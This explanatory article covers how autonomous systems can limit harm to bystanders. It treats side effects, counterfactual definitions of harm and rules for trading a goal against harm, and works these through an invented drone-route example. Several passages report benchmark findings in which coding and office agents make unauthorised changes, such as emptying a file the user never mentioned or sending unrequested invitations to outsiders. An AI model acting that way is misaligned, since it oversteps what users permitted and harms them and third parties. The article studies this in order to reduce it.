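# How an autonomous system can reduce harm to bystanders by choosing when and how it acts

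## A fixed goal, several ways to reach it, and the people nearby

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal set by people. Examples include delivery drones, driverless cars and software agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves). The people who set the goal seldom specify every detail of when and how to reach it. If a clinic wants a blood sample flown to a laboratory, the flight can leave now or tonight, cross the town centre or go round it, and use one type of aircraft or another. If a programmer wants two files merged, several sequences of commands would do it. These plans may all reach the goal, but they can differ widely in how much they harm people whom the goal does not concern.

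When a system's goal is fixed but the timing, route, tools and order of steps are open, the problem is to choose a plan with the people nearby in mind. For example, a car that drives through a puddle at full speed beside a crowded pavement soaks the pedestrians. If it slows down or takes another street, it reaches the same address and they stay dry.

The *target* is the person or thing the system directs its action at, such as a gunman whom a police robot has orders to stop. A *bystander* is anyone the action affects who is neither the system's user nor its target, such as the pedestrian at the puddle. A *means* is a change the goal depends on. In *AI Safety*, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2018) gives the example of a cooking robot that has to break eggs to make an omelette. A *side effect* is a change the system causes that is not part of its goal. Her example is a robot that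 carries boxes and breaks a vase it could have gone around.

Krakovna reserves the term "side effect" for disruption that the goal did not require. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, use it more widely. They count splashing a pedestrian as a side effect even if every road to the destination has puddles. The wider use suits a study of harm better, since the pedestrian gets equally wet whether or not the splash was avoidable. The term *avoidable harm* then covers harm that another available plan for the same goal would not have caused.

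### Why a score for the goal alone leaves bystanders out

In a classic example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a robot must move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can subtract points for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such harm in advance.

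A large environment has many features, and an objective that mentions only one of them implicitly gives the others a weight of zero. A system that maximises this objective will destroy something unmentioned whenever doing so brings "even a tiny advantage" for the task. It can do this without any error in its reasoning. A more capable optimiser should, if anything, find more of these small advantages.

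Amodei and colleagues also expected such disruption to be bad on average, because the present state of the world partly reflects what people want, so an arbitrary change is more likely to spoil something than to improve it. They accepted that a side effect everyone likes need not be avoided. They treated side effects as a stand-in for their real concern, negative externalities, the economist's term for harm to people outside a transaction. They proposed several remedies, including a penalty on change itself, which is the idea behind what researchers now call impact measures.

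The trouble can come from poor knowledge as well as a poor objective. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that if a car minimises travel time and its model of the world leaves out the splashing of pedestrians, its best policy is to drive fast through puddles. A model can also leave out useful actions. In Boston, driverless cars instructed not to hit obstacles stopped in front of seagulls that would not move. The instruction was sound, but the cars' model did not include the fact that edging forward would startle the birds into leaving. The developers later added it.

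Software agents can also reach a goal but cause harm in the process. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 150 harmless requests, then ran two hidden tests, one for whether the task was done and one for a particular kind of damage. On average, the agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the damage. In one task, the user wanted a script that appends one file to another, renumbers the lines, and does not append the same material again on a second run. The agent met the last condition by emptying the source file, which the user had not asked it to change. It could have met the same condition by keeping a record of what had already been merged.

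Chen and colleagues built the benchmark only from tasks that a weaker agent had completed while causing damage, so the 37% doesn't estimate how agents behave in ordinary work. It does show that stronger agents also cause damage on such tasks, and that a test of task completion alone misses this damage.

In the file example, the damage fell on the user, but agents that handle email and calendars can also affect outsiders. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports on 2,211 runs of office tasks by 11 language models. In 15.2% of all runs, the model made a change that the user had not authorised, as it did in 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal. About half of the runs with unauthorised changes had effects visible outside the workspace. For instance, an agent that moves a meeting may send unrequested invitations to another company's staff.

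Those figures count breaches of permission, whatever the consequences, and many come from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the successful runs still included an unauthorised change. In the same data, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 reached the goal about equally often (87.6% and 88.1%), but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. The rate of unauthorised changes was also higher when the object of the request belonged to a series or thread, such as a recurring meeting (22.1%), than when it stood alone (9.4%).

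No general remedy exists yet. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists as an open research problem how to define objectives without omitting important constraints or causing unwanted side effects.

### The terms of sequential decision-making

Much of the research on these questions uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a family of methods for making a sequence of decisions. Murphy (2024) sets out the standard terms in *Reinforcement Learning*, and a delivery drone can illustrate them.

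A *state* describes the situation at one moment, including the drone's position, its battery charge, and the time of day. An *action* is something the system can do in that state, and waiting is also an action. A *policy* is the rule that determines which action the system takes in each state. The *reward* is a number that measures how good an action is in a given state, for example 1 when the sample arrives and 0 at every other step.

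A *Markov decision process* combines these pieces into one mathematical model. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the reward, and the probability of each next state given the present state and the chosen action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything in the past that matters for the future. The best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards.

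Most versions of the model weight early rewards more heavily than late ones, by means of a *discount factor* γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. A reward that lies *k* steps ahead counts for γ to the power *k* of its face value, so that the total is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Discounting generally encourages a system to reach its goal sooner, which matters a good deal when waiting is safer. Murphy calculates that with a discount factor γ of 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to a system that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts.

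This model takes bystanders into account only if a designer makes two additions. The state has to include bystanders so that the system can distinguish a crowded square from an empty one. The reward, or a separate limit on the policy, also has to account for harm to them, or that distinction won't affect what the system does.

### A drone, two routes and two hours

In this invented example, a drone must carry a blood sample across a town. It can fly over the market, which takes 10 minutes, or along the river, which takes 16. It can leave at noon or at 21:00. The drone has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crashing in each minute of flight. How many people a crash hurts depends on *exposure*, the number of bystanders the action could hurt at that place and moment. A crash over the market at noon causes 0.2 casualties on average, or one for every five crashes.

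*Expected casualties* are the number of casualties in each possible outcome times the probability of that outcome, added up over all outcomes. For the market at noon, this is 10 × 1/100,000 × 0.2 = 0.00002, or an average of one casualty per 50,000 flights.

| Plan | Minutes | Chance of a crash | Casualties per crash | Expected casualties per flight | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market, noon | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.00002 | – |
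| River, noon | 16 | 0.00016 | 0.03 | 0.0000048 | 76% |
| Market, 21:00 | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 95% |
| River, 21:00 | 16 | 0.00016 | 0.005 | 0.0000008 | 96% |

Switching from the market route to the river route at noon removes 76% of the expected harm, waiting until evening removes 95%, and doing both removes 96%. Once the drone has waited until evening, the detour removes only a fifth of the remaining harm. The river flight is also *more* likely to crash because it lasts longer, so an operator who only minimized crashes would fly over the market.

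Flights of this kind are routine. Digital Health's *South west London expands NHS pathology drone deliveries* (2026) describes a service that has carried samples from a health centre to a hospital laboratory since February 2026, in just over three minutes against about 20 by road. Nor is the structure of the calculation peculiar to the example. *Risk Analysis of Unmanned Aerial System Operations in Urban Airspace* (2022), a study of Seoul, defines the risk to people on the ground at a given place and hour as

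risk = n × (1 − S) × P(fatal) × P(failure)

where *n* is the number of people at that place in that hour, *S* reflects how well the place shelters them, P(fatal) is the chance that the falling drone kills an unprotected person, and P(failure) is the chance that it loses control and comes down. The "casualties per crash" of the invented drone correspond to the first three factors multiplied together, except that they include the injured. In the Seoul formula only *n* varies with the hour.

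That makes the source of *n* important. A companion study, *Data-driven risk analysis of unmanned aircraft system operations* (2022), compares a map of where people live in Seoul's Jung district with a map of where they are between 13:00 and 14:00, and the two differ. A planner who had only the residential map could wrongly expect a market to be quiet at noon because few people live there.

Even hourly counts can miss people who are at risk. On 9 May 2019, at 10:39, a drone that had delivered blood samples in Zurich was flying back empty when its emergency system stopped the motors and ejected a parachute. The parachute's rope snapped on a sharp edge, and the drone fell about 100 metres into a wood. Nobody was hurt, but a playgroup was about 50 metres from the point of impact, in a wood that would have looked like a good place to fly over.

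The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board's *Final Report No. 2390*, on that accident, can also be used to check the invented crash rate of about 1 in 1,667 per hour. The Board assumed that a single rotor unit fails once in 1,600 hours. A drone with four rotors crashes if any one fails, which gives a rate of 1 in 400 per hour. For a drone with six rotors, the Board counted only crashes in which two rotors fail, and its simplified estimate was 1 in 85,333 per hour. The invented rate lies between these two figures.

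The percentages in the table do not depend on the crash rate, because it multiplies the expected casualties of all four plans equally. But the choice of aircraft can matter more than route and hour combined. Using the Board's rates and the invented casualty figures, a six-rotor aircraft flying over the market at noon has 0.0000004 expected casualties, compared with 0.0000033 for a four-rotor aircraft flying along the river at 21:00. This probably understates the six-rotor aircraft's risk, because the estimate covers only rotor failures, whereas the Board traced the Zurich crash to the severed rope and to vibrations of unknown origin that the flight software could not handle.

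Suppose the designer gives the drone a reward of 1 for delivering the sample and nothing else, with no discounting. The drone succeeds with probability 0.9999 over the market and 0.99984 along the river, and that difference of 0.00006 is enough to send it over the market. Flying at noon and flying at 21:00 have exactly the same expected reward, although the noon flight carries twenty times the expected harm, so chance or some detail of the programming would determine when the drone flies.

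Discounting breaks the tie by giving the highest score to the most dangerous of the four plans. If γ is 0.99 per minute and the clock starts at noon, a delivery over the market at noon is worth 0.90, one along the river 0.85, and either evening flight about 0.004. Some discounting is reasonable, because samples deteriorate and patients are waiting for results. Deciding how much delay a stranger's safety justifies means trading the goal against the harm. But a designer who chose this reward would be treating a nine-hour delay as the loss of nearly all the delivery's value, while giving no weight to a casualty in the market.

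## What counts as harm to a bystander

If a delivery drone crashes into a market and breaks a shopper's arm, it has clearly harmed her. Other cases are less clear, and a system cannot pick the least harmful plan without a definition that covers them. Under the most widely accepted definition, the *counterfactual comparative account*, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not happened. The drone's flight harmed the shopper because her arm would not have been broken if the drone had stayed on the ground.

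### Worse off than what?

Whether an action harmed a bystander depends on what would have happened otherwise, which can mean at least three things. In an invented case, a program controls two gates on a river and has the goal of keeping a town dry in a storm. A farmer downstream has a crop worth £100,000. The program opens the east gate, which keeps the town dry but ruins £40,000 of the crop. If it had left both gates shut, the river would have flooded the town and ruined £60,000 of the crop. If it had opened the west gate instead, the town would also have stayed dry, and the farmer would have lost only £10,000.

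| Comparison | Value of the crop in that case | Effect of opening the east gate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | £100,000 | Harm of £40,000 |
| Had the program done nothing | £40,000 | Benefit of £20,000 |
| Had it taken the best alternative plan | £90,000 | Harm of £30,000 |

A comparison with the time before the action mixes the program's effects with the storm's, so even leaving the gates shut would have counted as £60,000 of harm. A comparison with inaction separates the two, but the program then counts as having saved £20,000, even though opening the other gate would have saved £50,000. Inaction can also be reckless, since a car that "does nothing" on a motorway keeps driving at full speed.

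Comparing a plan with the best alternative measures avoidable harm, which matters most when a system is choosing between plans. But the result depends on which plans count as available, and without some limit, every failure to do a bystander a favour counts as a harm. Designers of impact measures face the same choice of comparison when they pick a baseline.

### Counterfactual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the comparative account into a formula. Whoever uses it must first name a *default action*, such as giving a patient no treatment. Then

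expected harm = E[max(0, U(default) − U(action))]

Here U is a person's wellbeing after each action in the same circumstances, and E is the average over all possible circumstances, weighted by their probability. The "max" counts a case in which the action made someone better off as zero, so it cannot cancel a case in which the action made someone worse off. Benefits go into a separate sum. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected wellbeing over the default. Richens and colleagues wrote the formula for a system's user, but U can also be a bystander's wellbeing.

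In their main example, a disease kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Both have an 80% survival rate. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 does no harm, because everyone who dies after it would have died without it. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have recovered untreated, so its harm is 0.1. Its survival rate still matches treatment 1's because it saves more people from the disease (40% of all patients, against 30%).

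An agent that maximises survival has no reason to prefer treatment 1. Richens and colleagues call an action *strictly harmful* if some alternative has at least as high an expected utility and does less expected harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful in this sense. A designer could score deaths after treatment 2 as worse than other deaths, but no fix of this kind works everywhere. Richens and colleagues proved that for any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, some change in how outcomes follow from actions makes a strictly harmful action optimal, even if the agent retrains after the change. The proof assumes only that there are at least two alternatives to the default and that the person's preferences depend to some degree on outcomes. It doesn't establish how likely such a change is.

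Ordinary caution cannot replace a measure of harm. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant program manages an investment. It can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make an extra trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to the return. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, however strong the penalty, and cancels the investment if the penalty is strong enough. Its objective does not distinguish losses it causes from losses the market would have caused anyway.

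The formula is hard to apply because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. If a trial found 50% survival without treatment and 80% with it, the harm rate could be anywhere from 0 to 20%, so its results could not be used to distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2. The 10% figure depends on assuming that the allergy is independent of the ability to recover unaided. In *Path-specific harm decomposition*, Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) derive the narrowest bounds possible from the data on the share of people an action makes worse off, and tighten them using individual characteristics such as age. Bystanders rarely take part in trials, so a designer will often have to rely on a causal model.

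*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar measure to systems that act step by step. Its harm rate is the share of people who fare worse under the action that is better on average. This share can be large even when the average outcome looks good.

### Harm as a shortfall that the action caused

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm using a *default utility*, the level of wellbeing treated as normal in the context, instead of a default action. An action harms a person if she ends up below the default and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. The harm is *strict* if, in addition, the alternative would have left her at least as well off.

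"Caused" has a technical meaning here. Under the usual test, an action caused an outcome if the outcome would have been different without the action. Halpern's test makes the same comparison but lets one hold other facts fixed as they actually were.

For example, a driverless car carrying Bob will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, and he would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence, which injures him less badly than the collision would have. If we hold fixed that Bob did not hit the stationary car, he would have been unhurt without the swerve, so the car harmed him. It did not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would in fact have been worse. Bob replies that he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and the model includes alerting him as an option, the harm was strict. Whether the car strictly harmed Bob therefore depends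 on which options it had, and the definition does not settle that.

The same authors put a number on harm in *Quantifying Harm* (2022):

harm = max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

where d is the default utility, u is the person's actual utility, and u′ is what she would have had under the alternative that makes the result largest. Suppose the customary tip on a restaurant bill is $20, but the customer has only $5. If she leaves all of it, she does the waiter no harm, because she could not have done better. If she leaves $1, the harm is $4. A customer with $30 does no harm by leaving $20, because the default caps what the waiter can expect.

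Under this definition, with recovery as the default, treatment 2 harms 20% of patients, since it caused every death that followed it. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because four in five of the patients who die after it would have survived treatment 2. Beckers and colleagues object that if "no treatment" is the default, a hospital that treats nobody would count as harming nobody. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is a point of comparison, not a recommendation, and that doctors normally judge a medicine's harms against a placebo.

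The 16% figure is misleading for planning. Giving everyone treatment 2 would have killed just as many patients, and in the example nobody knows in advance which patient needs which treatment. A system should compare its plans using what it can know when it chooses, even if hindsight would reveal a better choice for each person.

### Hard cases

In cases of *pre-emption*, one cause does harm that another would otherwise have done. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a military drone bombs a camp that turns out to hold refugees. Nearby rebels were about to kill them all. By the simple comparison, the bombing did no harm, because the refugees would have died either way. By the causal account, it did harm them, because they would have lived if the drone had not bombed the camp and the rebels had still killed nobody. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) takes a related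 approach, removing the backup cause from the model and then checking whether the outcome depends on the action.

Richens and colleagues handle such cases by counting only the harm that runs directly from the action to the victim, leaving out the action's effect on what others do. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller choose the causal paths that give the desired answer. Richens and colleagues reply that the causal account counts too much as harm. In their counterexample, a soldier is drowning while two enemy marksmen watch. One will shoot him if an officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the second marksman kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first marksman did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded. The causal account therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier, although the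 soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

Richens and colleagues also describe two cases that have the same causal structure but that most people judge differently. In one, a thief steals $1 from a man, which prevents a second thief from stealing $2. In the other, a woman shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. Only the thief seems to have harmed her victim. They conclude that *direct harm* and *total harm* are separate quantities. A planner has reason to track both. If the drone counted only total harm, it would have no reason to spare the refugees, and its decision would depend entirely on a forecast of what the rebels were about to do.

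Failure to help raises the opposite problem. If a man considers giving his golf clubs to a friend but keeps them, the friend is worse off than he might have been, yet few people would call that harm. Both accounts can match this view by making "no clubs" the default. If the friend is his caddy and has received a set every season, the default becomes receiving the clubs, and keeping them counts as harm. In each case the answer depends on a judgement about what the friend could expect, which neither formula supplies. A delivery drone that flies past an injured walker harms him only if looking out for people was part of its job.

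The default utility causes problems when two people affect the same victim. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a person keeps his golf clubs instead of giving them to a friend, and the friend is then robbed by someone who would have left him alone if he had been holding a club. For the robbery to count as harm, the default must be higher than the utility of someone who has been robbed. But then keeping the clubs also counts as harm, because the friend would not have been robbed if he had been given them.

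An action can harm someone and still leave them better off overall, as when a rescuer breaks a woman's arm while pulling her from a river. Beckers and colleagues count this as harm only if the rescuer could have saved her without the fracture and that better rescue is the default for comparison. Yan and colleagues separate the routes by which an action affects people. In their example, the direct route harms half of a population and the indirect route makes up their loss, while the other half experiences the reverse. Nobody ends up worse off, yet each route harms half the population. Opening the east gate likewise spared the farmer a £60,000 flood but cost him £40,000. A designer who looks only at the net gain may never search for a gate that would prevent the same loss at a lower cost to him.

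A risk that never leads to an accident harms nobody on either account. When a drone flies over a crowded market and lands safely, no shopper is worse off. But before take-off, the flight's expected harm was above zero, and a planner has to use that figure. The planner can learn little about it from a clean record, because even if one flight in 10,000 crashes, a year of daily flights has a 96% chance of passing without a crash.

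Expected harm does not always match how people react to small risks. Beckers and colleagues suppose that a car trip at the speed limit has a one in a million chance of a fatal accident, and that driving at 80% of the limit halves that chance. Most people still prefer the faster car. One can model this preference by treating such small probabilities as zero. That may describe passengers well, but it is a poor rule for a manufacturer, because a fleet making a million trips a day would have about one fatal accident a day at the speed limit and one every two days at the lower speed.

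### Whether harm gives a consistent ranking

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that choosing the less harmful of two options, again and again, can lead in a circle. They invent three ways of dealing with latent tuberculosis:

- With no treatment, one patient in six dies and the rest keep the latent disease.
- With strong antibiotics, half are cured with side effects and half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis.
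- With weak antibiotics, one in six is cured without side effects and the rest develop a less resistant form.

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with none, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong, but at least two thirds do worse with weak antibiotics than with none. Ranking treatments by how many patients do better on each can therefore go in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing expected utilities instead, which cannot produce a circle.

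The circle depends on changing the standard of comparison at each step. If a system scores every plan against the same default, each plan gets one number, so the plans can be ranked consistently. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) gives a more general defence by proving that preferences about what would have happened can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if one ranks whole sets of possible outcomes and not just the outcome that occurs.

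Weighing harms consistently does not by itself protect anyone. Koch and colleagues discuss an example by Gelman and Mikhaeil in which a player of Russian roulette chooses between a gun with a 1 in 6 chance of killing him and one with a 1 in 7 chance. If he gives half weight to a life saved by choosing the safer gun, he picks the more dangerous one. Koch and colleagues answer that such a weighting can make sense elsewhere, such as for a judge who worries more about the harm done by cash bail than about the crimes it prevents. But a system that acts near bystanders can face the same problem as the player, since giving extra weight to the harm it causes itself can raise the total number of deaths.

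Whoever chooses the default against which harm is measured may have an interest in how much harm is found. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing the side effects of software agents, calls for a contract that sets a safe default for every action in advance, so that an operator cannot wait for the result and then pick the comparison that makes it look best. The default is the action that serves the same intent with the least outside commitment.

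### Harm and unauthorised change

Researchers often measure something that is easier to observe than harm. The figures for office agents in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, for instance, measure "authorization noncompliance, not realized harm". An agent that adds an accurate but unrequested comment to a support ticket has overstepped its permission but probably harmed nobody. Conversely, if a manager authorises an agent to reserve the only large meeting room every afternoon, colleagues who need the room are worse off even though the agent did as it was told. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, add that a bystander can lose influence over her surroundings in ways that outcome-based measures of harm miss.

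The amount of change an action causes is also a poor measure of harm. Removing a heap of rubbish may change a yard as much as removing a heap of someone's tools, but only losing the tools leaves the owner worse off. Whether the change was unwanted is a better guide, but people can dislike a change that does them no harm and fail to notice one that does, such as a leak of their medical records. Permission is the weakest guide to whether bystanders are harmed, because it comes from the user, and the bystanders may never have agreed to anything.

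## Trading the goal against the harm

Safer plans are often slower or less likely to succeed, so a system that has estimated the likely harm of each plan also needs a rule for how much of its goal to give up to reduce harm. Researchers use three main rules, and each can pick a different plan from the same list.

In the formulas below, V is a plan's *goal value*, the number of points its result is worth to the user, and H is its expected number of casualties.

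The *weighted rule* subtracts the harm from the goal value, after multiplying the harm by a penalty weight λ (lambda):

maximise V − λH

The weight is the number of points the system will give up to avoid one expected casualty. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) analyses penalties of this form in which a measure of change to the environment replaces H.

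The *capped rule* sets a limit c on the harm and ignores any differences below it:

maximise V, subject to H ≤ c

When the system acts step by step, this becomes a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which the policy maximises the reward while keeping at least one other running total, here the expected harm, within a limit.

The *slack rule* puts the limit on the goal instead:

minimise H, subject to V ≥ V* − δ

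V* is the highest goal value any plan offers, and the slack δ (delta) is the number of points below V* the user is willing to accept. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) applies a *lexicographic* rule to side effects. The system compares plans on the goal first and on harm only when they tie, as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. Plans within δ points of V* count as tied, and the system chooses the least harmful of them.

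### The four drone plans

Suppose the clinic gives 100 points to a blood sample that leaves at noon and goes over the market. The river route takes six minutes longer, which lowers the value by 0.1 points, and waiting until 21:00 lowers it by 4. The last three columns show the score V − λH for three values of the penalty weight λ.

| Plan | Goal value | Expected casualties per million flights | λ = 1,000 | λ = 100,000 | λ = 2,000,000 |
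|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market, noon | 100 | 20 | **99.98** | 98.00 | 60.00 |
| River, noon | 99.9 | 4.8 | 99.90 | **99.42** | 90.30 |
| Market, 21:00 | 96 | 1 | 96.00 | 95.90 | 94.00 |
| River, 21:00 | 95.9 | 0.8 | 95.90 | 95.82 | **94.30** |

At noon, taking the river route loses 0.1 points per flight and prevents 15.2 casualties per million flights. The weighted rule therefore switches to that route once the penalty for a casualty exceeds 0.1 / 0.0000152, or about 6,600 points. Moving the river flight to the evening loses another 4 points per flight and prevents another 4 casualties per million flights, so the rule makes that change once the penalty exceeds 1,000,000 points.

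No weight makes the market at 21:00 the best option, because it beats the river at noon only at weights above about 1,026,000 and the river at 21:00 only at weights below 500,000.

Yet a cap of one casualty per million flights selects that plan, the market route in the evening, because only the two evening flights meet the cap and the market route is worth 0.1 points more. A slack of 1 point selects the river route at noon, because only the two noon flights are worth at least 99 points and the river route is the less harmful of them.

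### Why the rules disagree

The designer sets a different number for each rule. The penalty weight is the loss to the user that the system will accept to prevent one casualty, the cap is a limit on casualties, and the slack is a limit on the user's losses. With a penalty weight, the system compares how much each reduction in harm sets the user back with how much harm it prevents. With a cap or slack, the system can accept a large loss to the user for one reduction and refuse another that requires a smaller loss.

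Another difference is that a fixed penalty can never select the market at 21:00, whatever weight the designer gives to harm. On a plot of the four plans, with harm on the horizontal axis and goal value on the vertical axis, a straight line joins the river at noon to the river at 21:00. At one casualty per million, the line is at 96.1 points and the market at 21:00 is just below it, at 96. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for constraints over fixed penalties in machine learning, points out that a fixed penalty can reach only the plans on the outer edge of such a plot, not a plan in a dent like this one.

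The drone could also reach points on the line by choosing between plans at random. If it flew along the river every day, at noon on a randomly chosen one day in twenty and at 21:00 on the others, it would cause one expected casualty per million flights and earn 96.1 points on average. That is the same harm as the market at 21:00 and slightly more goal value. So if the cap applies to the average over many flights, the best policy is a random mix of plans. The capped rule picks the market at 21:00 only if the drone has to use the same one of the four plans every time.

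Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, note that in general the best policy under a cap may have to randomise, and may also depend on where the system starts. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) reports that, from a given start, a single cap requires a random choice in at most one state. Even then, on the one day in twenty when the drone leaves at noon, the expected harm is 4.8 times the cap. A designer who means the cap to protect people on every flight should apply it to every flight and accept the loss of a tenth of a point.

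*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no fixed weights can produce the required behaviour. A robot has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place between them. If the weights favour one region, the robot neglects the other. If all three places carry equal weight, every schedule scores the same, so the score can't guide the robot to the right one.

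They solve this by continually changing the weights while the robot works. A weight rises when the robot falls short of a requirement and drops when it exceeds it. They proved that the robot then meets every requirement in the long run and comes close to the best possible reward, although it never settles on a single policy. For the drone, the weight would stay near 1,000,000 and the flights would switch between the two river plans, with about one in twenty flown at noon.

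### Is the penalty weight arbitrary?

Critics of the weighted rule usually object that nobody knows the right weight. Goal value and harm are measured in different units, so the weight has to convert one into the other. Lindner and colleagues add that the range of useful weights can be very small. Designers often start with a high weight on harm, at which the system does nothing, and lower it until the system does its task. A single reduction can take the system from doing nothing to acting unsafely.

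The drone is an easier case. Flying along the river at noon is the best plan at every weight from about 6,600 to 1,000,000, a 150-fold range. Flying along the river at 21:00 is best from there to about 120 million, and above that staying on the ground is best. If a point is worth £2 to the clinic, the detour at noon is worthwhile for anyone who values avoiding a casualty at more than about £13,000, so people who disagree widely about the price of an injury can still agree on it.

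An operator who sets no explicit weight on casualties still trades them against the goal. One who flies over the market at noon when the river is available in effect values a casualty at less than 6,600 points. If the capped rule picks the market at 21:00, its choices imply inconsistent values for a casualty, above 1,026,000 points in one comparison and below 500,000 in another.

A more serious problem with the weighted rule is that a large enough goal value can outweigh any harm. With a weight of 100,000, the drone flies along the river at noon. If the clinic rated every delivery a hundred times as highly, the drone would return to the market route, because the detour would now lose it 10 points. That may be right when a patient's life depends on the sample, but the rule also gives users a reason to exaggerate how much their errands matter.

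### Caps and cheap reductions

A cap prevents this because the system may not exceed it, however much goal value it would gain. But a cap gives the system no reason to reduce harm that is already below the limit. Under a cap of 20 casualties per million flights, the drone flies over the market at noon, although giving up a tenth of a point on the goal would remove 76% of the expected harm.

Combining the two rules solves this problem. The system maximises V − λH subject to H ≤ c. With the same cap and a weight of 10,000, the drone takes the river route. The weight makes the drone reduce harm where doing so sacrifices little of the goal, and the cap still limits harm if the weight is too low or the goal value too high.

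A cap below 0.8 casualties per million rules out all four flights, so the drone has to stay on the ground. That is the correct result if the cap reflects how much risk the people below should have to bear, but if someone chose it because it was a round number, patients go without their test results for no good reason.

### Slack and severity

The slack rule limits how much the user loses, however much harm bystanders suffer. Suppose the drone carried something so dangerous that every plan caused a thousand times as many casualties. With a slack of 1 point, it would still fly along the river at noon, causing one casualty in about 208 flights. A cap of one casualty per million flights would ground it, and a weight of 100,000 would delay the river flight until 21:00.

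Saisubramanian and colleagues reply that they designed the rule only for side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical, such as a dirty rug or a splashed pedestrian. In their earlier survey, they call the approach unsuitable for safety-critical consequences. By that standard, the rule should not be used to decide where a drone flies if a crash could kill someone.

Within that scope, Saisubramanian and colleagues show how to calculate the slack. They find the best plan with all actions available, then the best plan with every harmful action removed. The difference between the two plans' totals is the smallest slack that avoids the side effects altogether. In their driving simulation, each square of road adds 1 unit to the total at high speed and 2 at low speed, and a car splashes only at high speed. If every route of 20 squares crosses two puddles, the car must slow down for both,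 so it needs a slack of 2 units to splash nobody.

If no plan avoids the harm, this calculation gives no finite answer, so they set the slack at 15% of the expected cost of the task. When the harm was avoidable, avoiding it had usually required no more slack than that. A slack of 15 points would admit all four drone plans and so select the river at 21:00.

They also acknowledge that the rule uses up all the slack even for a tiny improvement. It might give up an extra quarter of the task's value to remove a penalty of three units. A minimum rate of exchange would prevent this, but that rate would itself be a penalty weight.

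How an algorithm divides the slack among actions also matters. The paper's algorithm lets no single action lose more than (1 − γ)δ, where δ is the slack and γ is the discount factor. With the paper's γ of 0.95, a slack of 1 point allows a loss of only 0.05 points per action. If the drone chose its route in one step, it would have to stay over the market, because the river route loses 0.1 points.

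*Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) lets the order of a system's objectives depend on the setting. Its example is a car that puts pedestrian safety first in busy urban areas and travel time first on a highway. Policies made for different settings can conflict and send the car round in circles, so the algorithm checks that the goal is still reachable from everywhere and, if it isn't, revises the policies for the less important settings. This approach protects pedestrians where the designer expects them, but on the highway the car would still put travel time ahead of the safety of a driver standing beside a broken-down car.

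Shakerinava and colleagues study the strictest order, in which safety always comes first and the goal matters only when options are equally safe. Of the four flights, this order selects the river at 21:00. But under this order the drone would also delay by any amount for even the smallest reduction in risk, and if staying on the ground counts as an option, it would never fly. The researchers acknowledge that such an order suits only objectives that people cannot trade against each other, which may be uncommon in practice.

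For a system that can injure strangers, the strongest case is for combining a cap with a weight. The slack rule suits minor nuisances better, where the user mainly needs to know that task performance won't drop much.

### Asking people which changes matter

All three rules need a figure for the harm, but a robot in someone's home may not know which changes its owner minds. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) have the robot ask the owner. The robot sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it doesn't know about. It leaves the unknown ones alone unless it learns that it may change them.

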